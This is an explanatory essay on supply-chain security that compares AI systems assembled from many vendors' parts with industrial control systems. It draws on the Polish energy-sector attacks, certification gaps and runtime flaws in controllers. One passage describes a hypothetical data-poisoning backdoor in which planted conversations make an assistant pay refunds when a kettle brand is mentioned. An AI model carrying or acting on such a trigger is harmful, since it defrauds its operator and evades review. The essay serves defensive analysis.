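# Supply-chain security of AI systems built from many vendors' components, compared with multi-vendor industrial control systems

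## How industrial plants and AI systems are assembled from many suppliers' parts

Supply-chain security means protecting a system against faults and tampering that come in with the parts, software and services its owner gets from other organisations. Power stations, waterworks and factories have long faced this problem. They run on industrial control systems, the computers and devices that measure a physical process and control it by opening valves, starting motors or tripping switches. Engineers also use the wider term operational technology. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency and four other parts of the federal government, applies it to building automation and transport systems too. A plant usually buys its control equipment from several companies and pays another to make it work together.

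Companies now put AI systems together in much the same way. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that only a few organisations train large models from scratch, because it takes so many resources, and that others start from one of those models. They then add data, code, tools and computers from other suppliers. Plant operators faced the problems of this arrangement first, and which of their lessons apply to AI depends a good deal on how similar the parts are.

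### A substation at a wind farm

Electricity from a wind farm's turbines flows to a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage so that the power can go out onto the regional grid. Nobody normally works there. The grid company watches and controls the site from a distance, and service engineers log in remotely, so the substation holds a fair amount of computing equipment:

- A remote terminal unit (RTU) is a small computer that reads the substation's sensors, reports to the grid company and carries out its commands.
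- A protection relay watches for electrical faults and cuts off the faulty section.
- A serial device server connects equipment with old-style serial ports to an ordinary computer network.
- A firewall decides which network traffic may pass, and often gives engineers their remote access too.
- A cellular router carries messages to and from the grid company over the mobile network, as the main link or as a backup.

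The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national computer emergency team in Poland, covers an attack on 29 December 2025 that damaged equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms. The farms kept generating power, but the grid companies lost contact with them. The remote terminal units (RTUs) came from Hitachi or Mikronika, the relays from Hitachi, the serial device servers from Moxa and the firewalls from Fortinet. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds a Teltonika cellular router at one of the farms. A substation with a Mikronika RTU and one of each of the other devices would have products from five makers.

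Each device runs firmware, software that its maker installs and occasionally updates. Factories and heating plants often use a programmable logic controller (PLC) instead of an RTU. A PLC is a similar small computer that drives machinery. A controller may also contain a runtime, the software that executes the plant's control program. The controller's maker has often bought the runtime from another supplier.

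An engineering firm, not any of the five makers, builds the substation. It chooses the devices, connects them, sets the addresses and passwords, tests the result and hands it over.

### A customer-service assistant

The AI example is invented, but companies can buy or download all the kinds of parts it uses today. An online shop for household appliances hires a software firm to build an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and pays refunds.

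The firm starts with a base model, a large model that another company has trained on an enormous body of text and that others can adapt. Training gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits the training data. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to an input, and the developer can share them as a file. The software firm downloads this file from a registry, a public site that stores models, datasets or software packages. Hugging Face is the main registry for models.

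The base model writes fluently but hasn't been trained on how this shop handles complaints. So the firm buys a dataset of sample support conversations from a data company and trains the model a little further on them. This further training, called fine-tuning, can change all the weights, or it can leave them unchanged and produce a small extra file called an adapter. The adapter works properly only with the exact version of the base model it was trained on.

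A gateway library, ready-made code that the firm builds into its own program, passes customers' messages to the model and returns its answers. (LiteLLM is a real library of this kind. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that early in 2026 attackers published a tampered release of it that stole cloud credentials and access keys.) Two plugins connect the assistant to other systems. One searches the shop's orders, and the other pays refunds through a payment company. "Plugin" here covers any third-party tool, connector or packaged set of instructions that an AI system can use. When a customer asks where her washing machine is, the model produces a short request in a fixed format, containing the order number. The plugin's code turns the request into a query to the order system, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to write the answer. A hosting company runs the model on its own processors,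 since neither the shop nor the software firm owns suitable ones.

That makes six outside suppliers, counting one for each plugin, and the real number is far higher. Cesarano and Monperrus counted the packages pulled in by a representative set of 48 open-source projects that AI systems use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are packages they need in order to run. Those packages have dependencies of their own, and following the chain to its end gave 11,508 packages. For every line of code in the 48 projects, the packages they pulled in added nearly four more. If anything, this is an undercount, because the study followed the chain only one step for components in C and C++.

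### Suppliers, integrators and operators

The main international standards for the security of industrial control systems, ISA/IEC 62443, assign duties by role. *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview of the standards by the industry alliance ISAGCA, describes these roles. A supplier makes and supports a component. An integrator joins components from several suppliers into one working system, handling design, installation, testing and handover. An operator, which the standards call the "asset owner", runs the finished system and bears the consequences when it fails. The standards hold the operator accountable for security even where it needs the others to provide it. Maintenance firms support the system after handover.

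At the wind farm, Hitachi and Moxa are suppliers, the engineering firm is the integrator and the company that runs the farm is the operator. For the assistant, the suppliers are the model's developer, the data company, the gateway library's developers, the plugin makers and the hosting company. The software firm is the integrator and the shop is the operator. One organisation can have several roles. The shop would also be the integrator if it built the assistant in-house, and the model's developer is a supplier to the software firm but also an integrator of other people's datasets and libraries.

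VDE Verlag's *Concepts of IEC 62443*, a chapter from a handbook on the standards, uses passwords to show who normally checks what. The supplier should not build a fixed password into the firmware, because anyone who takes the firmware apart can find it. The integrator should change the default passwords and delete the temporary accounts its engineers set up during construction, which often have very simple passwords. The operator then has to keep the list of accounts up to date for years, for instance by closing an administrator's account when that person leaves. The supplier mostly does its share for a market, before it knows which site will use the device.

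The division of labour is much less settled for AI. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by a British innovation company and an Oxford University research centre, lists eleven "grey zones" where control or accountability is split or unclear. These include ready-trained models, outsourced data work, open-source software, third-party plugins and models that companies rent as an online service. Nearly everything in the shop's assistant falls into one of these categories. In the study's survey, 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, but there were only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so the exact figure isn't reliable.

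In the invented case, the developer would presumably test the base model in general, the software firm would test whether the assistant answers the shop's questions well, and the shop would watch for complaints. All three could do this carefully without anyone reading the support conversations or the plugins' code.

### The parts side by side

In March 2026, Australia's cyber security agency published a revised version of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), its advice for organisations that build or buy AI systems. Seven partner agencies joined it, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The advice lists six parts of the AI supply chain: data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Each has some counterpart in an industrial plant, though not always a close one.

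| Part of the AI supply chain | In the shop's assistant | Nearest industrial equivalent | How well they match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The support conversations, and the text behind the base model | Settings and measurements that engineers use to tune a controller | Poorly: tuning adjusts a program that people wrote, while training data produces the behaviour itself |
| Models | The base model and its fine-tuned version | A controller's firmware and control program | In position only: both decide what the system does, but nobody wrote the model's rules |
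| Software | The gateway library and the packages it needs | The runtime, operator displays, and libraries inside firmware | Closely |
| Infrastructure | The hosting company's servers, storage and networks | The substation's internal network and firewall | Fairly closely, though the substation's equipment is on site |
| Hardware | AI processors, with their own drivers and firmware | The RTU, relay and serial device server as physical devices | Closely |
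| Third-party services | Hosting, and any plugin that runs on its maker's computers | The mobile network, and remote maintenance by an outside firm | Closely |

The table has no separate row for plugins because a plugin counts as software if the software firm installs it and as a service if it stays on its maker's servers. The hosting company appears twice because it both provides the machines and runs them.

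### Parts that people can read and parts that they cannot

Cesarano and Monperrus's distinction between "symbolic" and "trained" artifacts explains the poor match for data and models. An artifact is any lasting object, such as a file, that the supply chain produces or uses. Symbolic artifacts, such as scripts, configuration files and the written instructions for a model, contain explicit logic that a person or a program wrote. An expert can work out what they do by inspecting them or rebuilding them from their source. The behaviour of trained artifacts, such as base models, fine-tuned versions and adapters, is encoded in learned numbers, and inspection alone does not reveal how they will behave.

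For example, an analyst can compare the original and altered firmware from the Polish attack and see both what the attackers changed and why the device stopped working. The attackers logged in to Hitachi remote terminal units and uploaded the altered firmware. CERT Polska compared the two files and found 240 extra bytes, all of the same value, at the point where the program starts. The processor could not execute them as a valid instruction, so the device failed and restarted in an endless loop.

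Suppose someone at the data company secretly adds conversations to the dataset that train the assistant to pay a refund to anyone who mentions a certain brand of kettle. If the software firm compared the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, it would find a huge number of small differences, as it would after any fine-tuning, but nothing to show that they involved kettles. To discover the fault, the firm would have to run the assistant and happen to mention the right brand.

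The distinction between components that people can read and those they cannot is not entirely clean. Firmware usually reaches a plant as machine code, without the source, and few operators have the specialist skill to read it. Anyone with a copy of a dataset can read the conversations in it, but that is not enough to tell what a model will learn from them. The distinction still matters a lot for the comparison, because the model's weights, which largely determine what the assistant tells customers and when it requests a refund, are not readable in the way that the substation's firmware, the gateway library, the plugins' code and the firm's written instructions to the model are. Cesarano and Monperrus attribute the lack of verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability in AI supply chains largely to this difference.

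### Default trust

Default trust means accepting a component or its messages without independently checking them, because of who supplied the component or where it sits in a network. CISA and its partners call this "implicit trust" and write that it no longer suffices in industrial systems, now that so many connect to other networks.

At the Polish substations, the Hitachi RTUs and the Moxa serial device servers still had their default logins at the time of the attack. Newer versions of the RTU firmware could check updates for a valid digital signature, but the check was off by default, and CERT Polska found no device with it enabled.

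Location in the network also mattered a lot. The cellular router connected to the grid company through a private mobile network. The grid company required its communication with the RTU to go over a serial line, to protect its own network from attacks from the substation, but it had no rule about the router's administration page. From that router the attackers crossed the private network to a controller at a heat and power plant serving about 50,000 people and logged in with the default password. CERT Polska now advises plants that cannot control or verify such a network to trust it no more than the Internet.

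Many operators still use old industrial protocols without basic checks on who sent a message or whether someone altered it on the way, according to February 2026 CISA guidance quoted by MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. An attacker can therefore pose as a legitimate device. Secure versions of these protocols have been available for more than two decades.

The software firm building the invented assistant might choose the base model because its developer has a good reputation and many others have downloaded it. The firm installs the gateway library and every package it depends on, and buys the support conversations after looking at a sample. Once the assistant is running, the model relies on whatever the order plugin returns, and the refund plugin issues refunds because the requests came from the assistant. The shop relies on the software firm.

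The firm could fix some of these problems, for instance by reading the plugins' code or requiring an employee to approve large refunds. The base model is harder to check because, although the firm can confirm that its copy matches the file the developer published and test the model as much as it likes, it usually has to take the developer's word for what went into the training data.

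## Why security review misses faults in multi-vendor industrial systems

Security review in an industrial project tends to follow the division of labour. The supplier tests its device, the integrator tests the installation against the contract, the grid company checks whatever connects to its network, and the operator looks after the plant once it is running. They can all do this reasonably well and still leave the plant open to attack, because an attacker can combine parts that they reviewed separately. The Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 are an unusually well-documented example, since investigators traced the attackers through equipment belonging to several organisations.

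### The break-in at the wind and solar farms

The attackers struck a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants on the same day as the farms, during cold weather and snowstorms. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

The Fortinet firewall at every affected farm was also the gateway to a virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection engineers use to log in remotely. Anyone on the Internet could reach the login, which required only a username and password, without a second factor such as a code from a phone.

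Nobody knows exactly how the attackers got in, because they reset the firewalls to factory settings afterwards, which destroyed most of the logs. CERT Polska found that some of the firewalls had in the past been vulnerable to flaws that let an outsider run commands on them, and a few had been vulnerable for long periods. It also had information that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at many sites. If that happened here, one stolen password could have given the attackers access to a series of farms.

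Many of the farms had divided their internal networks into segments to stop an intruder in one from reaching the others. But the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall that enforced this division. They probably used those rights to obtain a VPN account that could reach every segment. CERT Polska points out that they could have changed the firewall's configuration if no such account had existed. A checklist would have counted the perimeter and the segmentation as two protections, although both depended on the same firewall.

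### Factory passwords and an unused signature check

Once inside a substation, the attackers damaged the devices in order of their network addresses, probably with a script. When an attempt failed, the attack did not continue to the later addresses in that segment.

The attackers used an account named "Default", which had permission to replace the firmware on the Hitachi RTUs, to upload the corrupted file that made the devices restart endlessly. They logged in to the Mikronika RTUs with the factory password for an account with unlimited rights and ran a command to delete every file. In two cases they deleted essential files from Hitachi protection relays. They also reset the Moxa serial device servers, changed the passwords and set the network address to a value such as 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to refer to itself. Nobody could then reach the servers over the network to repair them.

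Some farms also had a Windows computer with Mikronika software, on which staff could see the state of the substation. Whoever set up these computers had often left a default administrator password on them, which the attackers knew and used to log in. On 29 December they ran a program that destroyed the data. They had prepared some of the machines three weeks earlier by adding a firewall rule named "Microsoft Update" to let themselves back in. Where the computer had a different password, the attackers tried to break it and failed, and the computer survived. This suggests that changing the default password was enough to prevent the damage, at least on these machines.

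A digital signature lets a device confirm that a firmware update came from its maker and that nobody has altered it since. Hitachi added a signature check in version 13.2.1 of its firmware, but three of the four versions running at the farms were older than that. The newest, 13.5.2.0, included the check but required someone to switch it on, and nobody had. Switching it on might not have helped, because the check had a flaw that let an attacker bypass it, which Hitachi fixed only in version 13.7.7. A buyer who asked whether this product line supported signed firmware would have been truthfully told yes, even though the check was not protecting any of the farms' Hitachi devices on the day of the attack.

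Hitachi was less at fault in the relay case. The attackers deleted the files through the relays' file-transfer service, which has a built-in account. According to CERT Polska, this default account would have been disabled automatically if the installer had followed Hitachi's recommendations.

### What kept working

The damage to the RTUs cut the grid companies off from the farms but did not interrupt generation. Poland's transmission company saw no effect on the national grid's stability. CERT Polska calculates that the grid would have stayed stable even without the output of all 30 farms, but says the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation if they had tried.

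At the larger of the two heat and power plants, which supplies nearly half a million customers, the attackers had been inside the office network for a long time, with signs of an intruder as early as March 2025. They had stolen data and held privileged accounts. When they tried to spread their data-destroying program, security software on the plant's computers detected the malicious activity and blocked it. Unlike most of the protections at the farms, this software worked even though the attackers had valid accounts.

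### From a wind farm to a heating plant

At about seven that morning, a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at the smaller plant. Staff got them running again quickly, and no customer lost heat or power. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. It reported the event only for information. CERT Polska knew about that day's other attacks and investigated the event as one of them. The analysis took more than three months.

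Investigators traced the attack to a WAGO controller with a built-in cellular modem. The attackers had damaged the controller before they left, and the investigators could not recover any data from it in the laboratory. They first suspected that the controller was open to the Internet, but records of Polish Internet addresses ruled this out. They then learned that its SIM card belonged to a private mobile network managed by the grid company, and from there they followed the attack back to a wind farm.

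The wind farm's cellular router, made by Teltonika, was connected to the substation by a serial line to the RTU, which the grid company required, and by an ordinary network cable to a segment managed by the compromised firewall. The attackers could use that cable to reach the router's administration page and its SSH service, which lets an administrator type commands from another computer. The company that installed the system had changed the router's default password. CERT Polska could not find out how the attackers learned the new one, or whether they got in through a flaw in the router. The attackers logged in several times in December and used SSH to build a tunnel, through which the router forwarded their traffic into the private mobile network as if it were the router's own.

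From 18 December they searched that network for other devices. The network was meant to let substations and similar sites communicate with the grid company's control centre, which does not require the sites to communicate with each other. But it allowed any device to connect to any other, which CERT Polska calls a misconfiguration. CERT Polska surveyed organisations that use such networks and found that the same arrangement was common in Poland.

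One of the devices the attackers found was the WAGO controller at the heating plant. Its administration page was open to the mobile network, and the "admin" account still had the default password. The maker had disabled SSH on that side by default, but an administrator can switch it on, and the attackers now had administrator access. They built a second tunnel through the controller into the plant, where the controller was connected to both the supervisory software staff use to run the plant and the devices that control the main processes.

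The attackers spent a week exploring. They tried to log in to the plant's own firewall from the inside, using "admin", "user" and a name associated with a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable energy sites. This attempt and another three days later both failed, but that didn't stop the attackers because they were already behind the firewall. On the morning of 29 December they connected to three models of Siemens controller. According to the plant's staff, someone had switched the controllers to STOP mode and set a password that prevented anyone from restarting them or changing their programs. The staff quickly restored the controllers by resetting them and loading backups, but this erased the logs.

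An inspector visiting in mid-December could have asked reasonable questions and received satisfactory answers while attackers were already moving through the network. The RTU communicated with the grid company over a serial line, the installer had replaced the router's default password, the plant's controller was hidden from the Internet, and the plant's firewall refused unauthorised logins.

An ordinary inspection would have caught the basic mistakes, such as the Internet login without a second factor and the controller with its factory password. A better password on the WAGO controller might well have stopped the attack there. But inspecting each device separately would not have revealed the attack route. Each device on the route had some reason to be connected to the next, and no single organisation was responsible for the whole route.

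| Part of the route | Who was responsible | What was left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wind farm's firewall | CERT Polska does not name the company that configured it | An Internet login with only a password |
| The cellular router | An outside company installed it, and the grid company set the rule for its link to the RTU | The administration page, for which nobody had set a rule |
| The private mobile network | The grid company managed it, and a mobile operator kept the traffic logs | Any device could connect to any other |
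| The WAGO controller | It stood at the heating plant with a SIM card for the grid company's network, and CERT Polska does not name the installer | The default password, on a page open to the mobile network |
| The plant's internal network | Presumably the plant, as operator | The controller could reach the equipment that ran the turbine |

The WAGO controller is the most awkward entry because the plant may have thought of it as part of the grid company's communications, while the grid company may have thought of it as the plant's equipment. CERT Polska does not report what either believed. The grid company's serial-line rule was meant to protect only the grid company, and it did not protect one customer from another.

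The simplest fix would probably have been in the mobile network. CERT Polska recommends client isolation, a setting that stops connected devices from contacting each other. It would have closed this route without changing any device at either site. CERT Polska also recommends that organisations include private mobile networks in their penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. A tester hired to test only the wind farm or only the heating plant might not have had permission to test the connection between them.

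### Weaknesses that come with the product

An installer can change a default password but can do much less about a controller built without a way to check who is sending it commands. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023), in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, looked for design weaknesses of this kind in 45 product families from ten large vendors, including Siemens, Honeywell, Emerson and Schneider Electric.

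The three researchers chose products that were common among customers of Forescout, a security company where two of them worked. The sample is therefore a good guide to what large companies and public bodies had installed, but not to everything on the market. Forescout also sells monitoring for such equipment, so it benefits if buyers worry about it. This matters less because the method is detailed.

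For each product, the researchers read the manuals and listed the security features, including ones the maker might not advertise as such, like a physical key switch. They then recorded the network traffic while they operated the device. Because a recording contains only the messages sent while it runs, and encrypted ones are unreadable, they also reverse-engineered the software to find the code that composes and interprets messages. This let them work out the rules of protocols that the vendors had never published.

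Using these rules, the team examined whether each protocol checked who was sending a message and what the sender was allowed to do, kept secrets from eavesdroppers, and detected altered messages. They also examined whether someone could use the protocol to disable the device. They paid particular attention to dangerous operations, such as stopping a controller or replacing its firmware. A second person checked every finding, and the team used working demonstration attacks and the vendors' replies to remove mistakes.

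Wetzels and colleagues reported 53 weaknesses, and every product had at least one that they considered trivial. More than a third of the weaknesses would let an attacker obtain login details, for example because a device sent passwords over the network in readable form or had a fixed password built into its software. Others would let an attacker change settings or firmware, or run any program on the device.

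Firmware was a particular weak point. 78% of the product families, excluding five to which the question did not apply, had no cryptographic signing, so their devices could not verify that an update came from the manufacturer. 62% of the devices received updates over an ordinary network connection. Only 51% required a login for updates, and some of those used a fixed password that anyone could extract from the software.

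The control programs were no better protected. Plant engineers write these programs and load them into a controller as part of their normal work, and none of the products checked a signature on them. Most of the products compiled the program to machine code and ran it directly on the processor, and all but one of these did nothing to confine it. Anyone who could load a control program could therefore run any code, often with full control of the device.

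A key switch on the front of a controller can prevent this if staff leave it in the "run" position and turn it to "program" only for planned work. Only 17% of the devices had separate positions for the two modes. Even on those, an attacker could wait for a maintenance visit and load a program while the switch was set to "program".

Much of this stems from how plants were once laid out. Protocols that don't check the sender were tolerable when only someone inside the plant could send a message. Wetzels and colleagues recount that earlier researchers reviewed published security advisories and concluded that manufacturers had designed these products for use inside a secure network. The wind farms' network stopped being secure when someone took over the firewall.

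### How certified products kept their flaws

Seventy-four percent of the products in the study had at least one security certificate. Some came from ISASecure, a programme based on the IEC 62443 standards, and others from General Electric's Achilles scheme or the French cybersecurity agency. Wetzels and colleagues found that certified products still had the kinds of flaws that the standards cover. They give several reasons for this, most of which would apply to almost any technical certificate.

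A certifier always examines a defined object, which may be a whole system or a few of its components, and the definition can be very narrow. Wetzels and colleagues mention evaluations that left out the maker's own engineering functions or another company's networking libraries, both of which are obvious places to attack. This is much the same mistake as in the grid company's RTU rule, which covered the serial line but made no one responsible for the router's administration page.

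Security reviewers often run functional tests, which confirm that a product has a feature and that the feature works in normal use. For example, the laptop software an engineer uses to program a controller may require a password. The tester enters a wrong password, the software refuses it, and the tester records that the product has authentication. But in some products only the laptop software checks the password, and the controller accepts commands from anyone. An attacker can write a small program that sends the same commands directly to the controller. The test would miss this because the tester used the product as its maker intended.

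To find the fault, someone has to examine the protocol between the laptop and the controller, which is harder when the protocol is proprietary. A laboratory can test a published protocol by sending the device large numbers of malformed messages and checking whether it handles them correctly. If the protocol is unpublished, the auditors need the source code or the specification. Without either, they must do the kind of reverse engineering that Wetzels and colleagues did, which takes a lot of time. Evaluations are therefore likely to leave out proprietary protocols, even though these often carry the most dangerous commands.

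Auditors can interpret the security levels in IEC 62443 very differently, because the standards distinguish them with phrases such as "moderate resources" and "sophisticated means". The levels run from 1, protection against unintentional misuse, to 4, protection against state-backed attackers. Wetzels and colleagues give the example of a teenager who enjoys hacking competitions and, with a few free weeks and some free software, could defeat most of the proprietary extensions to Modbus, a common industrial protocol. It is not clear whether she counts as a level 3 or level 4 attacker.

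The levels are also cumulative, so a product that moves up from level 1 must meet new requirements as well as the ones it has already met. Wetzels and colleagues worry that auditors will check only the new requirements, and that a login judged good enough to prevent accidents will therefore end up in a product certified to withstand intelligence services. They did not observe any audits, so this is a prediction, but it is plausible for auditors with limited time.

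Some vendors advertised uncertified products as "based on" IEC 62443, in some cases at level 3 or 4. A purchasing department could easily mistake that claim for certification.

The 74% figure does not mean that certification failed for 74% of products, because Wetzels and colleagues do not identify which flaw each product's certificate should have caught. A certifier could also fairly object that a level 1 certificate offers protection only against accidents, so a successful attack does not contradict it. I would accept that for a flaw that takes skill to exploit, but hardly for a password sent across the network in plain text. The certificates in the study date from early 2023 at the latest, so the figures do not measure how well the schemes work now.

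### The suppliers' side

Wetzels and colleagues sent every finding to the vendor concerned, and the vendors disputed many of them. The researchers accepted the vendor's view in fewer than five cases. In another 11 to 14, the two sides never agreed, and most of these cases involved just two vendors. Another vendor did not reply. This is the researchers' account, and the vendors might describe the disputes differently.

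A plant may have devices that are decades old, so vendors keep insecure options in new controllers to make them work with the old equipment. Some vendors argue that such an option is not a vulnerability. Yokogawa, for instance, refused to register a vulnerability for the unsigned firmware of its STARDOM controllers. These rely on a checksum, a number calculated from the file, which reveals accidental damage but not tampering, because an attacker can calculate a new one. Emerson took a similar position on five of the findings and issued no advisories for them.

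No plant can replace everything at once, so vendors have a reason to keep the old option. But keeping it is reasonable only if the operator knows about it. Operators usually learn of flaws from public databases, and if a flaw isn't listed there, a security team may spend its time on a minor one that is.

Vendors also argue that announcing a flaw before a fix is ready helps attackers, and one delayed disclosure for months for this reason. Wetzels and colleagues reply that the flaw is in the plant whether or not anyone announces it. This reply is stronger when the operator can act on the news, for example by moving the device to a better-protected part of the network. If the operator has no staff to do that, an early warning may only help attackers.

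When no fix exists, vendors commonly advise operators to protect the edge of the network and monitor it. This advice is sound but limited. Operators still need to know which devices and protocols are weak, and vendors are often reluctant to tell them. Attackers can also enter through the edge itself, as they did in Poland.

### Equipment the operator does not know about

All the reviews described so far start from a list of equipment. In waterworks, the list itself may be wrong.

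Exposed controllers are an old problem in industrial systems. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and put an anti-Israel message on its screen. Censys' *Research Report* (2024) describes the device as an Israeli-made Unitronics controller, open to the Internet, of a type that ships with default passwords. The default password was 1111, according to Policy Gradients' *America's Sewer Systems are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks*. The attackers apparently searched for the product with little regard for who owned it, and they found at least 11 American targets, including a brewery and an aquatics centre.

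In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 exposed controllers at US water systems, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, much as those in Poland had done. Some utilities had to run equipment by hand or tell residents to boil their water. Reports linked the attacks to an Iranian group, but the attribution was uncertain.

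OneLayer's *Cellular network visibility gap exposed at water utility control systems* traces the attacks to vulnerable cellular modems that vendors and integrators had installed. In Plymouth, Minnesota, a field controller was connected to a modem on the public mobile network, with no security device in front of it. The affected controllers came from Rockwell Automation, Siemens and Schneider Electric, so choosing a different brand would have offered little protection. OneLayer is a vendor writing on its own blog, so its explanation deserves some caution, but it fits with CISA's response. Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT* quotes the agency calling on integrators, as well as owners and operators, to take exposed controllers off the Internet.

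A November 2026 study by the security company Securin found hundreds of water controllers open to the Internet, and contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising (reported in Udinmwen, 2026, *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*). The study also found that 42% of the security flaws in US water equipment have no fix. Taking the equipment off the Internet is one of the few things a utility can do about those flaws, but it first has to know that the equipment is there.

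A scan from outside can find a controller, but it often can't establish who owns it, let alone who connected it. For example, Forescout (2026) found fifteen devices in Eagan, Minnesota, with neighbouring network addresses, similar serial numbers and identical GPS coordinates. They would fit the city's water utility, which has 20 wells and two treatment plants, but Forescout could not confirm that they belonged to it.

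Securin also has a commercial interest, since an earlier article of its own cites its vulnerability-tracking product and argues that a small utility cannot watch its outer network alone. Its claim about contractors is still plausible. The United States has more than 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 10,000 people and have no dedicated security staff. A contractor who would otherwise have to drive an hour to reset a pump has a good reason to install a modem, and a utility without security staff may have nobody who would notice it.

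### Failures to look for in AI systems

None of these failures depends on pumps or turbines. A reviewer can look for each of them in an AI system:

1. Unsafe defaults: a component arrives with a weak setting, or with a protection switched off, and no later organisation changes it.
2. Uncovered entrances: the requirements deal with a component's main use and omit another way in, such as its administration page.
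3. Trust by location: a component obeys any message that arrives over a connection its owner believes to be private.
4. Shared points of failure: one password opens many sites, or several protections depend on the same device.
5. Untested protections: reviewers confirm that a safeguard exists without trying to get round it.
6. Unread parts: reviewers leave out whatever they have no documents, source code or time to understand.
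7. Unrecorded additions: a contractor or supplier adds a component or connection that is missing from the operator's list.
8. Missing warnings: a supplier knows about a weakness, but the organisations that use the component do not hear of it.

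## Components hidden inside other suppliers' products

A controller's nameplate normally shows which company built it, but not which company wrote its runtime. Writing a runtime takes specialised skills, so many manufacturers buy one and sell it as part of their own product. If someone finds a flaw in a runtime, operators often can't tell whether their controllers are affected because they don't know which runtime is inside them.

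### One runtime, thirteen vendors

ProConOS is a runtime from Phoenix Contact, a German maker of automation equipment. Wetzels and colleagues found it several times while taking apart other companies' controllers. Its communication protocols already had two entries, numbered 2014 and 2019, in the CVE system, a public catalogue of software flaws. Both entries named only Phoenix Contact and its controllers. The researchers searched public sources and their own files for other products that used the runtime or its protocols, and listed thirteen vendors, including ABB, Emerson, Yaskawa, Yokogawa and the robot maker KUKA.

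The catalogue listed the 2014 flaw under ProConOS, so an operator who searched for Yokogawa would have missed it. In 2016 the catalogue listed the same flaw again as a fault in Yokogawa's STARDOM controllers, without mentioning the earlier entry. Owners of other vendors' products that contain ProConOS could have read both entries without suspecting that either might apply to them.

A list of the companies that bought ProConOS would not have shown which products a flaw affected. A manufacturer can use the runtime without its protocols, move a protocol to a different network port, change the code, or sell the runtime under another name. Emerson's ControlWave controllers, for example, run ProConOS but use Emerson's own protocol for engineering work, so a flaw in Phoenix Contact's protocols does not necessarily affect them. Phoenix Contact presumably knew who its customers were, but only each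 customer knew how it had used the software.

ControlWave has another ProConOS weakness. CISA's public notice, *Phoenix Contact ProConOS and MULTIPROG*, describes a missing integrity check that could let an attacker load a malicious control program, and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. Earlier researchers had pointed out the possibility, but nobody had registered it. Wetzels and colleagues requested a single CVE number for all the vendors concerned, and worked with Phoenix Contact and two government-backed or industry response teams to contact those vendors one by one. The researchers' text gives the number as CVE-2022-31800, but CISA's notice gives it as CVE-2022-31801 and still has Phoenix Contact's name at the top.

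### CODESYS and the wait for an update

CODESYS, from a German company of the same name, is a much more common runtime. The company reports more than 500 manufacturers, about 1,000 device types and well over 10 million compatible controllers, and Limes Security's *PLC2Shell* (2026) repeats these figures.

The CODESYS runtime has had the same problem as ProConOS. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL Continues* (2022) describes Festo controllers that anyone on the network could restart without a password. CODESYS had already published the two flaws responsible, but had not identified which devices had them. Festo had also shipped its controllers with an unsafe configuration of the runtime, which CODESYS could not have discovered by examining its own code.

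More recent notices still leave much of this work to the reader. CERT@VDE's *CODESYS Control Runtime* (2026), a September notice from a German team that coordinates security reports for automation companies, lists 18 CODESYS products with exact version numbers. For other manufacturers' controllers, it states only that those built with the CODESYS toolkit have the flaw if they let two or more programs connect at the same time. An operator therefore has to know whether the manufacturer used the toolkit and whether the controller allows simultaneous connections.

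Limes Security, a company that tests industrial equipment, found about 40 flaws in CODESYS software. CERT@VDE published the first eleven on 24 and 30 November 2026. The worst lets an attacker run any code on a controller without logging in. Limes Security demonstrated this on the runtime for three operating systems and on a Schneider Electric controller. In the laboratory, its researchers also kept their access after a restart, and only reinstalling the firmware removed it.

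An attacker with this much control could change how the process runs while the operator's screen, which gets its readings from the same controller, still showed normal values. Most plants cannot check what code a controller is running, so after installing the update they still do not know whether someone had already compromised it. A tampered controller could also arrive as a spare part or inside a new machine.

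How quickly an operator can install the fix depends on how the plant bought the runtime. Plants that run CODESYS as a program on an industrial computer can get updates directly from CODESYS. A fix for Windows is available, and CODESYS plans one for Linux in December 2026. In an ordinary PLC, the runtime is part of the manufacturer's firmware, so the operator must wait for the manufacturer to release a new firmware version containing the corrected runtime. The operator then has to schedule the update, which usually requires stopping the process, as ThreatRoundup's news summary *PLC2Shell* (2026) points out.

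The 10 million figure overstates the immediate danger because it counts all compatible controllers, not just those running a vulnerable version. ThreatRoundup reports that Limes Security found 1,094 CODESYS devices reachable from the Internet and no evidence of attacks. These findings are only partly reassuring, because the WAGO controller in the Polish heating plant was not reachable from the Internet.

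The manufacturer Festo no longer includes CODESYS in its automation software, according to CERT@VDE's *Several CODESYS vulnerabilities in Festo Automation Suite* (2026). Customers now download and install it themselves, so they can see the component and update it without waiting for Festo, but they must also deal with its flaws. Whether this makes them safer depends on someone at the plant keeping track of the updates.

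### Models built on other models

A model can pass through several suppliers in much the same way. Suppose a large developer releases a base model, and a second company fine-tunes it for customer service. A hobbyist then merges the result with a model that writes good French, for instance by averaging the two sets of weights. Someone else compresses the merged model by storing each weight less precisely and uploads it under a new name. The software firm building the shop's assistant downloads that file. The firm has dealt with one supplier, but at least four others have shaped the model, including whoever made the French one.

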